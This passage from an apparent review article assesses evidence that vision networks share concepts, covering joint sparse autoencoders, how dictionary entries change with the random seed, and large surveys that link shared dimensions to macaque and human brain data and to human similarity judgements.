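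Two networks can share information without sharing concepts. Suppose network A has a direction for dog faces, while B has only directions for fur and for round outlines. Dog faces are usually furry and round, so B's encoder can combine the two directions into an entry that fires on most dog faces. This lowers the loss because A's decoder uses a dog-face entry to reconstruct A's activations. The entry would then often fire for both networks on the same images and look like a concept that B has, even if nothing in B uses that combination. An encoder trained this way is partly a probe for what the other networks represent.

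One check is to train an ordinary dictionary on B alone and look for the same entry, since nothing in that training favours agreement with A. Thasarathan and colleagues did this for all three networks. They paired the shared entries one to one with those in each network's own dictionary, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity between its vectors was above 0.5 (1 means they point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles). Of the shared entries, 38% had a match in the ViT's own dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Random vectors produced almost no matches.

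Most of the shared entries had no counterpart, even with a lenient threshold. Thasarathan and colleagues take this to mean that joint training can find concepts that separate training misses. A sceptic would say that these concepts are artifacts of joint training. Both readings assume that an ordinary dictionary reliably lists the concepts in its network.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

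That assumption is doubtful. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted an entry as shared if comparing encoder vectors and comparing decoder vectors both matched it to the same entry in the other run, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Two runs shared 42% of their entries for a dictionary of 32,768 entries on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B.

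Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. These entries were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. For example, one run had an entry for articles and other common words in legal language, and the closest match in another run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

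They studied only language models, but vision dictionaries have the same problem. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 four times with different seeds and reports a cosine stability of about 0.5. Thasarathan and colleagues compared a joint dictionary with a separate one for DINOv2 and found an area under the curve of matched similarities of 0.36, which should equal the average similarity. A joint dictionary and a separate one are therefore less alike than two separate ones, though even those don't agree well. The dictionaries differed in other ways, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.5 is only a rough guide to what joint training adds. A second ordinary dictionary for each network would have been a better baseline than random vectors.

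Accurate reconstruction does not show that a dictionary's entries are reproducible either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched entries rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction with 5 million was already close to the result with 500 million.

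The instability may be less damaging than these percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested one explanation with artificial data that had 100 known features. Eighty pointed in separate directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Different runs nearly always recovered the first 80. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of 20 vectors can represent the plane about equally well, but the runs still found roughly the same plane.

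If the same thing happens in vision networks, a shared entry may have no counterpart in a separate dictionary because that dictionary covers the same few dimensions with differently placed vectors. The missing counterpart would then not show that joint training found a concept the separate dictionary missed, or that it made one up. Researchers could check this by comparing the subspaces that groups of entries span, instead of matching entries one at a time.

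In large-scale tests, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also found that stable entries contain most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. A further result from Thasarathan and colleagues fits this finding. Among the 1,000 entries that co-fired most, the average similarity to the separate dictionary was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. This is decent evidence that joint training did not create most of the widely shared entries for DINOv2 and the ViT, but the evidence is weaker for SigLIP and for the thousands of entries that co-fire less.

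How stable a dictionary appears across training runs also depends on how the runs start. *Archetypal SAE* proposed a constraint that appeared to make dictionaries much more stable, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that all the runs had started from the same dictionary. When the runs started independently, the constraint gave no advantage in that paper's tests. Testing the stability of a joint dictionary would therefore also require independent starts.

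### Forcing the same entries to fire

In a universal sparse autoencoder, each network's encoder keeps its own top K entries, so two networks may keep different ones for the same picture. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) prevents this with a step called Global TopK, which adds up each entry's scores across all the networks and keeps the K entries with the highest totals. Every network then uses those entries, but with its own values.

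Suppose K is 1. Network A gives dog face a score of 9 and fur a score of 2, while B gives dog face 1 and fur 4. The totals are 10 for dog face and 6 for fur, so dog face is the active entry in both networks, although fur would be active in B if only B's scores were used.

The second change is to the loss, which trains each network's code to reconstruct that network's own activations and, through a term with weight λ, those of every other network. All the encoders take part in every training step, which replaces the random choice.

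Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on DINO and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, using captioned photographs and 8,192 entries. To measure agreement, they took the 50 test images that activated an entry most in each encoder and counted the labels on them. With counts a_c and b_c for label c in two encoders, the score is

J = Σ min(a_c, b_c) ÷ Σ max(a_c, b_c)

If the counts are 40 dogs and 10 cats in one encoder and 30 dogs and 20 cats in the other, J is (30 + 10) ÷ (40 + 20), or 0.67. The averages over all entries were:

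| Method | Entries chosen | Weight λ on rebuilding other networks | Average J |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | jointly | 1 | 0.80 |
| SPARC variant | jointly | 0 | 0.73 |
| SPARC variant | separately | 1 | 0.26 |
| SPARC variant | separately | 0 | 0.17 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | separately | not applicable | 0.22 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing the entries jointly, a rule that largely guarantees the result. If an entry can be active only on the same images in every encoder, its top 50 images in each come from the same limited pool. A score of 0.73 without any requirement to rebuild other networks shows that the rule works as intended, but it is only weak evidence of what the networks had in common beforehand. The earlier objection therefore applies more strongly to SPARC than to the universal sparse autoencoder.

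The same rule makes the reconstruction results harder to interpret. SPARC rebuilt one encoder's activations from another's code with an R² of 0.41 to 0.56. However, the scores of all the encoders, including the one being rebuilt, determine which entries are active. If the evaluation selected entries as the training did, the code already contained some information about the activations being rebuilt.

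The comparison with the universal sparse autoencoder probably also makes SPARC look better than it should, because the baseline barely represented one of its three encoders and so couldn't be expected to align all three. In the run by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, it reconstructed DINO's features from DINO's own code with an R² of 0.11. Thasarathan and colleagues had reported 0.77 for DINOv2, and Zhu and Luo's retrained version averaged 0.61. The different mix of encoders may explain part of the gap.

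SPARC does solve the practical problem of entries that fire in some encoders but never in others. In the baseline run, only 45% of entries ever fired in all three encoders, and 39% never fired in CLIP's text encoder. In SPARC, every entry fired either in all three (84%) or in none (16%). This matters for concepts that seem unique to one network. An entry may never fire in SigLIP because the dictionary's encoder for SigLIP failed to learn it, even if SigLIP represents the concept.

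One SPARC entry responded to both cats in photographs and the word "cat" in captions. Aligned entries like this let a researcher use a caption to locate objects with DINO, which has no text encoder. In a test of this kind, the average overlap with the correct regions was 0.143, a little below the 0.157 for CLIP's ordinary similarity between text and image. A shared index could be useful for this even if joint training produced part of the agreement. However, it modestly reduces the accuracy with which each network rebuilds its own activations.

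### Giving each network a private dictionary

Both designs still have a separate dictionary vector for each entry in each network, and neither has a place set aside for concepts that belong to one network. Zhu and Luo's gated bottleneck autoencoder adds one. It first converts each network's activations to a common length with a fixed random projection, giving a_i. A single encoder, the same for all networks, turns a_i into a sparse code z_i. Each entry has a gate g between 0 and 1, which divides its activation between a shared dictionary and a private one:

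a_i ≈ (g × z_i) D_shared + ((1 − g) × z_i) D_i

One term of the loss pushes each gate towards 0 or 1. A second rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing the activations on its own, and a third rewards different networks for using the shared entries in the same way.

On DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT, the shared and private dictionaries together reached an average R² of 0.60. The shared dictionary alone reached 0.54, and the private ones alone 0.11. The loss explicitly favours the shared dictionary, and Zhu and Luo acknowledge that the division depends on a setting they have no principled rule for choosing. These scores therefore don't show that nine tenths of what the networks represent is universal.

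They also compare the 0.54 with the 0.20 that the universal sparse autoencoder scored across networks, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.20 is for rebuilding one network's activations from a code computed from another network, while the 0.54 is for rebuilding each network's activations from a code computed from those same activations, which is much easier.

A little geometry suggests that the "shared" entries are less shared than their name implies. Because the projections are random, the three networks' vectors for the same patch are nearly at right angles. If all three networks used the shared entries identically, they would all get the same rebuilt vector, and the best choice would be the average of the three targets. For targets of length 1, the squared error would be

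(2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3

so the shared dictionary could explain at most about a third of the variance. The reported 0.54 is well above that. The networks must therefore often use different shared entries, or the same ones in different amounts. The shared dictionary may even hold several entries for dog faces, each serving mainly one network.

There is some alignment, though. Zhu and Luo used an image's shared reconstruction from one network to search another network's shared reconstructions for the same image or category. This worked up to a hundred times better than using the private reconstructions or the projected activations, which performed at about chance, but the success rates were still low.

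Zhu and Luo also tried the shared dictionary on a fourth network, CLIP. They froze the dictionary and trained a linear adapter and a private dictionary for CLIP. The shared part reached an R² of about 0.5, and the shared and private parts together reached 0.83. This is encouraging, but the trained adapter replaces the fixed projection of the original design. In that design, the target was the projection's output. If the target here is the adapter's output, the adapter can raise the score by discarding whatever the dictionary can't express.

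### Images and words inside one model

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) asked whether a dictionary entry means the same thing for images and text within a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each image patch separately, so an entry for a park bench might also fire on scattered patches of grass.

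Their structured autoencoder first groups patches into regions, using how strongly the patches attend to each other inside the model and how close together they are. If s(j, g) is how strongly entry j fires in region g, one penalty is proportional to

Σ_j (Σ_g s(j, g))²

An entry that fires with strength 1 in one region adds 1 to the penalty, while an entry that fires with strength 1 in each of three regions adds 9, so the penalty favors entries that fire in only one region. A second penalty favors solutions in which the patches within a region activate the same few entries.

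In layer 15, the average overlap between an entry's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. This confirms that the penalties had their intended effect, but it is weak evidence that the concepts improved, because the same grouping method produced the regions used for training and for scoring.

Liao and colleagues also had language models summarise what each entry responded to in images and in text, and judge whether the two summaries were consistent. Among the entries that responded to both, the consistent share rose in all four layers tested. But fewer entries responded to both. Multiplying the two shares gives the fraction of all interpretable entries that were consistent across images and text:

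| Layer | Respond to both: ordinary → structured | Consistent among those: ordinary → structured | Product: ordinary → structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

In three of the four layers, the structured dictionary had a smaller fraction of entries that mean the same in images and text, though it does seem to fix entries that spill over into unrelated parts of an image. We would need to examine the individual entries to tell whether those it lost from the shared group were false matches or real concepts that the penalties confined to images.

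## Surveys of many networks, and comparisons with brains and human judgement

The joint dictionaries covered three or four networks each, too few to tell whether a concept recurs because of the networks' designs, their tasks or their training photographs. Two surveys compared far more networks, using units that are easier to compute than a learned dictionary. Both also checked whether the units shared across networks best match brain activity.

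### Predicting one network from another

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) investigated why some representations in vision networks resemble activity in the human visual cortex. The networks might have designs or tasks similar to the brain's, or almost any system that learns from natural images might develop some of the same representations. If the second explanation is correct, the representations in a network that resemble the brain's should also be the ones it shares with other networks.

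Their units are principal components, which are perpendicular directions in a layer's activation space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They computed each layer's components from 72,128 photographs, keeping only each neuron's highest activation in each image, not its location.

To score a component d of network A, they tried to predict it from another network, B. They used a separate set of 872 photographs, and fitted a weighted sum of B's activations to the values of d on four fifths of them. The correlation between the predicted and actual values on the remaining fifth shows how well B predicts d. They rotated the fifths, repeated the procedure with every other network in place of B, and took the median:

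universality(d) = median over other networks m of corr(d, prediction of d from m)

A component that rises for pictures of dogs scores near 1 if most other networks each have a weighted sum of activations that predicts it. These networks don't need a matching neuron, so the component is shared in the looser sense, as a direction. For networks that differed only in their random start, Chen and Bonner also replaced the weighted sum with the single best-matching predictor. All the scores fell, but they remained strongly correlated with the originals.

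The preprint of the same title, Chen and Bonner (2024), describes four main sets of networks:

| What differs within the set | Networks | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 20 ResNet-18s | 36,596 |
| Architecture | 19 ImageNet classifiers | 149,743 |
| Training task | 9 ResNet-50s | 43,132 |
| Random weights, without any training | 20 ResNet-18s | 9,413 |

In all three trained sets, most components scored near 0 and a small minority scored very high. The high-scoring components appeared at every depth, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiment the neurons with good matches were mostly near the input.

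Some of the low scores probably reflect the limits of the test. Each fit used about 700 photographs, while an average ResNet-18 in the first set has about 1,800 components and an average network in the second has about 7,900. With more predictors than photographs, many weighted sums fit the training images equally well, and the chosen one may predict new images badly even if B contains the information. The small minority is therefore better read as a lower bound on what the networks share.

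### Universal components and the human brain

Chen and Bonner also compared the same components with brain activity, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Eight people had viewed the 872 photographs in a scanner, which recorded responses from about 15,000 small volumes of visual cortex in each person. Chen and Bonner ran the same regression with each person's fMRI responses in place of network B, then averaged the eight scores to get a component's brain-similarity score.

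Chen and Bonner found that components with low universality also had low brain similarity, and that brain similarity rose sharply among the most universal components. Very few components were easy to predict from the brain but hard to predict from other networks. If a network's resemblance to the brain depended on having the right architecture or task, there should be many such components, found only in networks with that architecture or task. The pattern held in each layer, each network and each person, and correcting for noise in the fMRI data didn't change it.

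Chen and Bonner used simulated data to show that the two scores don't have to be correlated. Some of the simulated components were shared among networks but absent from the brain, and others were present in the brain but not shared among networks. Untrained networks also had some universal components, because natural images produce regular responses even in random filters. But these components resembled the brain much less than the universal components of trained networks did.

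To see what the universal components represent, the researchers took the 100 most universal ones from the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks. When they reduced these to two dimensions, the images formed clusters such as people, sports, animals and food. Distances in this plot correlated at 0.35 with distances between the meanings of the images' captions, measured by a language model. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal components, and 0.03 for the most universal components of untrained networks, which mainly tracked gradients of brightness. The contrast is large, although the test is coarse because a two-dimensional plot loses most of what 100 components contain.

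For each network and each person, Chen and Bonner made a table of how similar every pair of images is, and correlated the two tables. When they rebuilt each network's activations from only its ten, or even five, most universal components, the correlations improved slightly for the trained networks.

Human vision seems to have consistent structure in thousands of dimensions, not just ten. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found that the variance of fMRI responses declines gradually, roughly as a power law, across four orders of magnitude of dimensions. The similarity tables barely reflect most of this structure, so a network can match one without the finer dimensions, as in the example of the missing dog-face direction.

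Another concern is that principal components favour high-variance directions, which might be universal simply because their variance is high. Chen and Bonner found that the leading components are usually more universal, but some of the top ten score as low as components ranked far below them, so variance only partly explains which components recur.

*Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (Hosseini et al., 2024) addressed the same question. Mahner and colleagues cite it and Chen and Bonner's work for the finding that structure shared by networks matches human visual cortex better than model-specific structure does. They note that neither work explains what the shared structure contains, although the clusters of animals and food gave a hint.

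### Describing 162 networks with fifty dimensions each

Mahner and colleagues surveyed 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (a design that uses neither convolution nor attention) and 3 hybrids. One of the 162 was untrained. They used 22,248 images from THINGS, a database of photographs of nameable objects, taking 12 from each of its 1,854 categories.

To avoid having to match neurons, the researchers measured the distances between images in each network's second-to-last layer and converted them to similarities between 0 and 1:

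S(i,j) = exp(−distance(i,j)² ÷ 2σ²)

The number σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. They tuned it for each network, usually to between 0.4 and 0.5 times the median distance. If σ is half the median, two bulldogs a quarter of the median distance apart have a similarity of 0.88, and a bulldog and a lorry at the median distance have a similarity of 0.14. Pairs much further apart have similarities close to 0. The table therefore mainly records which images are near each other, and agreement about neighbours is also the kind that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction.

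The next step explains each table with 50 dimensions. Every image i gets a number W(i,k), called its loading, on each dimension k. No loading may be negative, and the loadings have to reproduce the similarities as closely as possible:

S(i,j) ≈ Σ W(i,k) W(j,k), summed over k = 1 to 50

Suppose one dimension is "dog" and another is "green". A bulldog on a lawn loads 0.9 on dog and 0.3 on green, a spaniel on a lawn loads 0.8 and 0.4, and a fern loads 0 and 0.9. The similarity between the two dogs is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.84, while the similarity between the bulldog and the fern is 0.27, all from green. A dimension can only add similarity, so any two similar images must share at least one dimension.

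The ban on negative loadings also solves most of the rotation problem. Rotating all the rows of W together leaves the sums unchanged, so without the ban any rotated set of dimensions would explain the table equally well. A rotation usually makes some loadings negative, which rules it out. An extra assumption of this kind lets a researcher get from similar distances to individual shared concepts. However, Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that such dimensions can't recover features in superposition or features that encode a concept at several levels of abstraction.

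Each dimension is now a list of 22,248 loadings, one per image, so researchers can compare dimensions from different networks directly. The agreement between dimension u in network A and dimension v in network B is their squared cosine:

s(u,v) = (u · v)² ÷ (‖u‖² ‖v‖²)

The Hungarian algorithm then pairs the 50 dimensions of A one to one with the 50 dimensions of B. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks, corrected for chance.

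### Why non-negative dimensions need a correction

Two lists without negative numbers can't have a negative cosine, and they will usually have a positive one even if they are unrelated. Suppose each of two dimensions has a loading of 1 on a random half of the images and 0 on the rest. They overlap on about a quarter of the images, which gives a cosine of 0.5 and a squared cosine of 0.25. If each loads on only 1% of the images, the squared cosine is about 0.0001. Without a correction, dimensions that load on many images would seem more universal than those that load on few. Choosing the best pairing raises the chance scores further.

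Mahner and colleagues use the same kind of correction as Gröger and colleagues. They shuffle the images in network B 1,000 times, redo the matching each time, and rescale each score against the level that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. Random noise still scores about 0.03 on average, because about one comparison in twenty exceeds that level by chance, and scores below it count as zero rather than as negative.

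### How much the networks share

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54, with an average of 0.196 for the trained networks. All fell well short of 1, partly because the factorisation itself varies. Repeating it on the same network from different random starts gave a median corrected agreement of 0.84. If that is taken as the ceiling, the most universal dimension reached 64% of it and the average dimension less than a quarter. Retraining the network as well would introduce further differences and lower the ceiling.

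The one-to-one rule also lowers the scores. If A has one dimension for animals while B has separate dimensions for mammals and birds, neither of B's dimensions will match A's closely, although B represents the same distinction. Mahner and colleagues chose this rule to test whether the same individual dimension recurs. When they let several dimensions match the same one, the scores rose only slightly.

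Most networks had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all universality scores and at least one in the bottom quarter. The ranking of networks by average universality stayed similar when the images or the set of networks changed. It correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in cluttered scenes and at odd angles, and at 0.97 with rankings from random subsets of 32 networks.

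The researchers extracted dimensions from randomly initialised versions of 79 architectures and compared them with those of the 162 trained networks. The untrained networks' dimensions scored only 0.047 on average, against 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for the raw pixels. So the dimensions that trained networks share don't come from the images or the architecture alone. But untrained networks averaged 0.223 when compared with one another, slightly higher than trained networks did.

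A high universality score is not by itself evidence of learning, because untrained networks also share dimensions, probably because they all process the same image statistics. Training replaces these with a different set of shared dimensions. Dravid and colleagues found few matching neurons in untrained networks, which is compatible with this result because networks can represent the same images as similar without having neurons that match.

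### What people saw in the dimensions

Mahner and colleagues grouped the 8,100 dimensions into 1,059 clusters and had people rate one dimension from each. Raters saw the 64 images that loaded most strongly on the dimension, with no more than one image from each category. They said whether the images shared an object or concept (semantic), an appearance such as colour or texture (visual), both, or neither. Excluding participants who failed an attention check left 432 of the original 570.

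Raters found no common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% were semantic or both semantic and visual. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at all levels of universality. A semantic dimension for prepared food had a universality of 0.30, a dimension for green plants rated "both" had 0.29, and a visual dimension for round objects like dials and wheels had 0.15. A dimension that all ten of its raters called "neither" had 0.01.

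The raters often disagreed about individual dimensions. The typical rater gave the majority's label about two thirds of the time, and the "both" label was especially unstable. But this disagreement can't easily explain the difference between 4% and 78%. Showing one image per category could also have hidden very narrow dimensions, since a dimension for bulldogs would appear as one bulldog among 63 images of other things. With only 50 dimensions to cover 1,854 categories, there were probably few dimensions that narrow.

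Mahner and colleagues checked the result in a way that needs no raters. For each dimension they computed how much of the variance in its loadings lies between object categories:

η² = variation between categories ÷ total variation

η² is the share of the variation in a dimension's loadings that lies between categories. It is high for a food dimension, because all 12 photographs of a pizza have similar loadings. It would be lower for a dark-background dimension, because the loadings would differ from one pizza photograph to another. Random loadings would give an η² of about 0.08. About 78% of the variation was between categories in the most universal tenth of dimensions, compared with about 29% in the least universal tenth. Across all dimensions, η² and universality correlated at 0.63.

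The researchers also tried to predict the loadings from the meanings of the category names, as represented by a language model, and separately from simple image properties such as brightness, edges and colour. A dimension's universality correlated at 0.62 with how well the names predicted it, and at 0.00 with how well the image properties did.

Universal dimensions can also have visual content. When three language models that can process images described the dimensions, universality correlated with both the semantic content (0.64) and the visual content (0.40) of the descriptions. One description of the food dimension mentioned close-ups of dishes on white plates or in bowls. The raters called the dimension semantic, but they couldn't tell from the pictures whether it responds to food or to things on round white plates. This is the same ambiguity as in Räz's shiny tube example, and agreement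 among networks doesn't resolve it.

The semantic result might also depend on the choice of layer, since the second-to-last layer of a classifier has to separate objects. Mahner and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, with new ratings:

| | Early | Middle | Late | Second-to-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average universality | 0.377 | 0.349 | 0.243 | 0.196 |
| Correlation of universality with being interpretable | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
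| Correlation of universality with semantic content | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Networks agree most in their early layers, where only 3% of the dimensions are purely semantic. Universal dimensions are therefore semantic mainly in the later layers. The link between universality and interpretability holds at every depth, so I think it is the more general finding.

### Mostly visual dimensions in an earlier study

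The semantic result seems to conflict with earlier work by some of the same researchers. According to Mahner and colleagues' later summary, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) derived similar non-negative dimensions for a small set of networks and found that visual properties dominated them.

The two papers address different questions, though. The 2025 paper is about what most of a network's dimensions are like, and the 2026 survey of 162 networks is about which dimensions recur across networks. Both findings would be true of a network with ten semantic dimensions and forty others if only those ten reappeared in other networks. The later ratings are consistent with this, since raters called only 19% of the dimensions in the second-to-last layer purely semantic. The survey doesn't show that vision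 networks represent mainly objects and concepts, a conclusion that would conflict with the 2025 paper. The most universal dimensions don't dominate a network's similarity structure either.

### Whether the design of a network matters

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Across networks, average universality was almost uncorrelated with the number of parameters (0.08) or with accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). By contrast, Huh and colleagues found that more capable networks were more alike, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. But the two studies used different measures, and a large share of Huh and colleagues' networks came from a single family.

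For other design choices, the researchers compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect. In the table, ω² estimates the share of the variation in scores that group membership explains, and g is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The p values are corrected for multiple tests.

| What differed | Networks | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|---|
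| Architecture | 64 | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Task, in the Taskonomy networks | 23 | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other training without labels | 10 | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Training with captions, without them, or both | 9 | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet with 1,000 categories or a larger version | 12 | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

The evidence on architecture is fairly good. With 64 networks, a large effect would probably have shown, though the confidence interval for ω² extends up to 0.29. The small groups, with nine or ten networks, provide only weak evidence that there is no effect. A difference of 1.76 standard deviations is large by any usual standard, and it missed the significance threshold only because of the correction for several tests.

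The training task clearly matters in Taskonomy, the largest group of networks used to test its effect. These ResNet-50 networks were all trained on the same images, but each on a different task, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. Object and scene classification produced the most universal dimensions, followed by tasks about three-dimensional shape, geometry and flat image structure, with denoising last. The kind of task accounts for more than half of the variation among these networks (ω² = 0.60).

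Mahner and colleagues add that the Taskonomy networks all scored relatively low, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set. They attribute the low scores to narrow training tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the group includes networks that classify objects, as many of the high-scoring networks do. The training images probably matter too.

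A comparison of four versions of AlexNet, trained with the same objective on different photographs, suggests the same. The one trained only on faces had the lowest universality, at 0.056. The one trained on scenes scored 0.086, and the two trained on varied objects scored 0.102 and 0.106. The face collection was more than twice the size of ImageNet, so a lack of images didn't cause the low score. Four networks provide only suggestive evidence. In a preliminary test on networks from the same family, Chen and Bonner found that some components still recurred across networks trained on faces, scenes and objects. Those components were again the ones that most resembled the brain.

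Seven large CLIP networks trained on different datasets got very similar scores, which Mahner and colleagues take as evidence that the choice of data matters little. But all seven datasets are huge collections of captioned pictures. The result shows that one such collection is about as good as another, but not what would happen with very different pictures.

The score can also be misleading for unusual networks, because universality is an average over the networks in the comparison, and 64 of the 162 were ImageNet classifiers. A network that estimates depth will score low if most of the others classify objects, even if all depth networks share the same dimensions. Leaving out networks of the same architecture didn't change the ranking much, but that doesn't control for a shared task. Recomputing the scores with equal weight for each kind of task would help. The evidence supports the conclusion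 that no single design choice explains universality, but it doesn't show that universality is independent of task or data.

### Monkeys, people and the odd one out

Mahner and colleagues then compared the networks with recordings from two macaques that had seen the same 22,248 photographs. The electrodes were in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway important for recognising objects. Each recording site picked up the combined activity of several nearby brain cells, and 298 sites were reliable enough to use. For each network, they predicted the activity at each site from the 50 dimensions and correlated the predictions with responses to new images.

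The average correlation was 0.355 for trained networks and 0.162 for untrained ones. Networks with more universal dimensions gave better predictions. Across the 162 networks, universality and prediction accuracy correlated at 0.74. At the late depth, just before the second-to-last layer, they correlated at 0.91.

The comparison with people used about 4.6 million judgements. In each one, a person saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. A network's choice is the picture outside the most similar pair, with similarity measured on the network's dimensions. Shown a bulldog, a spaniel and a lorry, a person and a network should both choose the lorry. A network's average universality correlated at 0.76 with how often it agreed with people.

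These correlations compare whole networks, and the narrowly trained ones may score low on both measures for some other reason. So the researchers also split each network's dimensions into the more universal 25 and the less universal 25. The universal half agreed with people on 42% of the choices and the other half on 37%. Guessing would give 33%, so the universal half's advantage over guessing was more than twice as large. The universal half also predicted IT activity significantly better. Because both halves come from the same network, differences in training can't explain these gaps.

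Object categories could still explain this agreement, since networks, monkeys and people may all separate dogs from lorries and agree about little else. When Mahner and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each network's dimensions follow categories, the correlation with IT prediction barely changed (0.74 before and 0.76 after), but the correlation with human choices fell from 0.76 to 0.58. The adjustment removes only differences between networks in their average category structure and leaves the categories themselves in the data. A direct test would compare images within a category, such as one bulldog with another. The researchers tried this, but 12 photographs per category were too few to distinguish real agreement from chance.

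Among untrained networks, universality had no relation to IT prediction (0.06), but it correlated at 0.67 with how well a network matched human choices, even though those matches were barely above chance. Some of the link between shared dimensions and human choices may therefore come from image statistics and architecture rather than learning. The link with IT looks specific to trained networks, which fits Chen and Bonner's finding that the universal components of untrained networks resemble the human brain only weakly.

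### Making networks more human-like

All of this evidence is correlational, apart from one experiment. Mahner and colleagues compared nine networks with versions that had been trained further to imitate a teacher network, which reflected human judgements of similarity. The further-trained versions came from *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025). Universality rose in eight of the nine, from an average of 0.203 to 0.258. Agreement with people in the odd-one-out task rose from 48% to 58%, and the average correlation with IT activity rose from 0.352 to 0.404.

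The improvement on human choices is unsurprising, since human similarity judgements shaped the training. The rise in universality is more informative, because pushing a network towards human judgements also moved it towards what other networks represent. This result would be more convincing with a control in which the same networks receive equal training from a teacher without the human judgements. The sample is also small, at nine networks, and the confidence interval for the average rise runs from 0.011 to 0.100.

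Chen and Bonner discuss two possible reasons why brains and networks agree. One is efficient coding, the idea that a visual system should represent natural images as economically as possible. This explains fairly well why early filters for edges and orientation are so common, but it's unclear whether it extends to deep layers. The other is that both learn the real factors behind images, such as objects, materials and lighting, because these help with many tasks. Neither survey tests one explanation against the other.

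### Networks and pictures chosen by people

If shared dimensions are semantic, this may be because people chose everything in the comparison, not because of anything general about vision. Engineers build and publish networks for tasks that people find useful. The labels in ImageNet are human categories, and photographers take pictures of things people care about. THINGS contains only objects with names, with 12 pictures of each, so any dimension that groups objects by name can explain a lot of variation.

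Mahner and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their networks are biased towards useful tasks and may not cover the full range of possible visual representations. They also write that researchers still need to test complex scenes and images with little human relevance. ObjectNet doesn't resolve the objection, because its photographs also show everyday objects.

Human category names can't be the only source of agreement, because both surveys included networks trained without labels. The macaque results are stronger evidence. Nobody trained the macaques to name 1,854 kinds of object, yet the universal dimensions predicted their brain activity better than the other dimensions did. The choice of networks and photographs also can't explain why some dimensions within a network recur and others don't, because that choice was the same for both.

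But none of this shows that the same dimensions would recur in networks with very different visual experience. The macaques saw the same photographs of human objects, and the networks trained without labels mostly learned from photographs taken by people. The low scores of the face network and the Taskonomy networks suggest that the shared dimensions come at least partly from this similar visual experience. A harder test would compare networks trained on microscope slides, satellite images or footage from the sea floor, using pictures from all of these sources. Dimensions for food and animals would presumably disappear, and it's hard to guess what would remain besides edges and textures.

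## Whether networks rely on the concepts they share

A concept can recur in many networks without being very important in any of them. Two of the studies already discussed measured how important shared concepts are, and their results seem to conflict. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. In their joint dictionary, how often an entry fires in all three networks at once correlates with its importance at 0.63, or 0.89 among entries with at least 1,000 joint firings. Mahner and colleagues found almost no relation between universality and importance, with a correlation of 0.01 across all 8,100 dimensions and a median of 0.08 within single networks.

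### Two meanings of "important"

Thasarathan and colleagues measure importance by energy. For entry k, with vector D_k in a network's dictionary,

Energy(k) = ‖(average activation of k) × D_k‖²

If a dog-face entry has an average activation of 0.05 over all patches and its vector has length 2, its energy is (0.05 × 2)², or 0.01. Entries with more energy contribute more to the average rebuilt activation.

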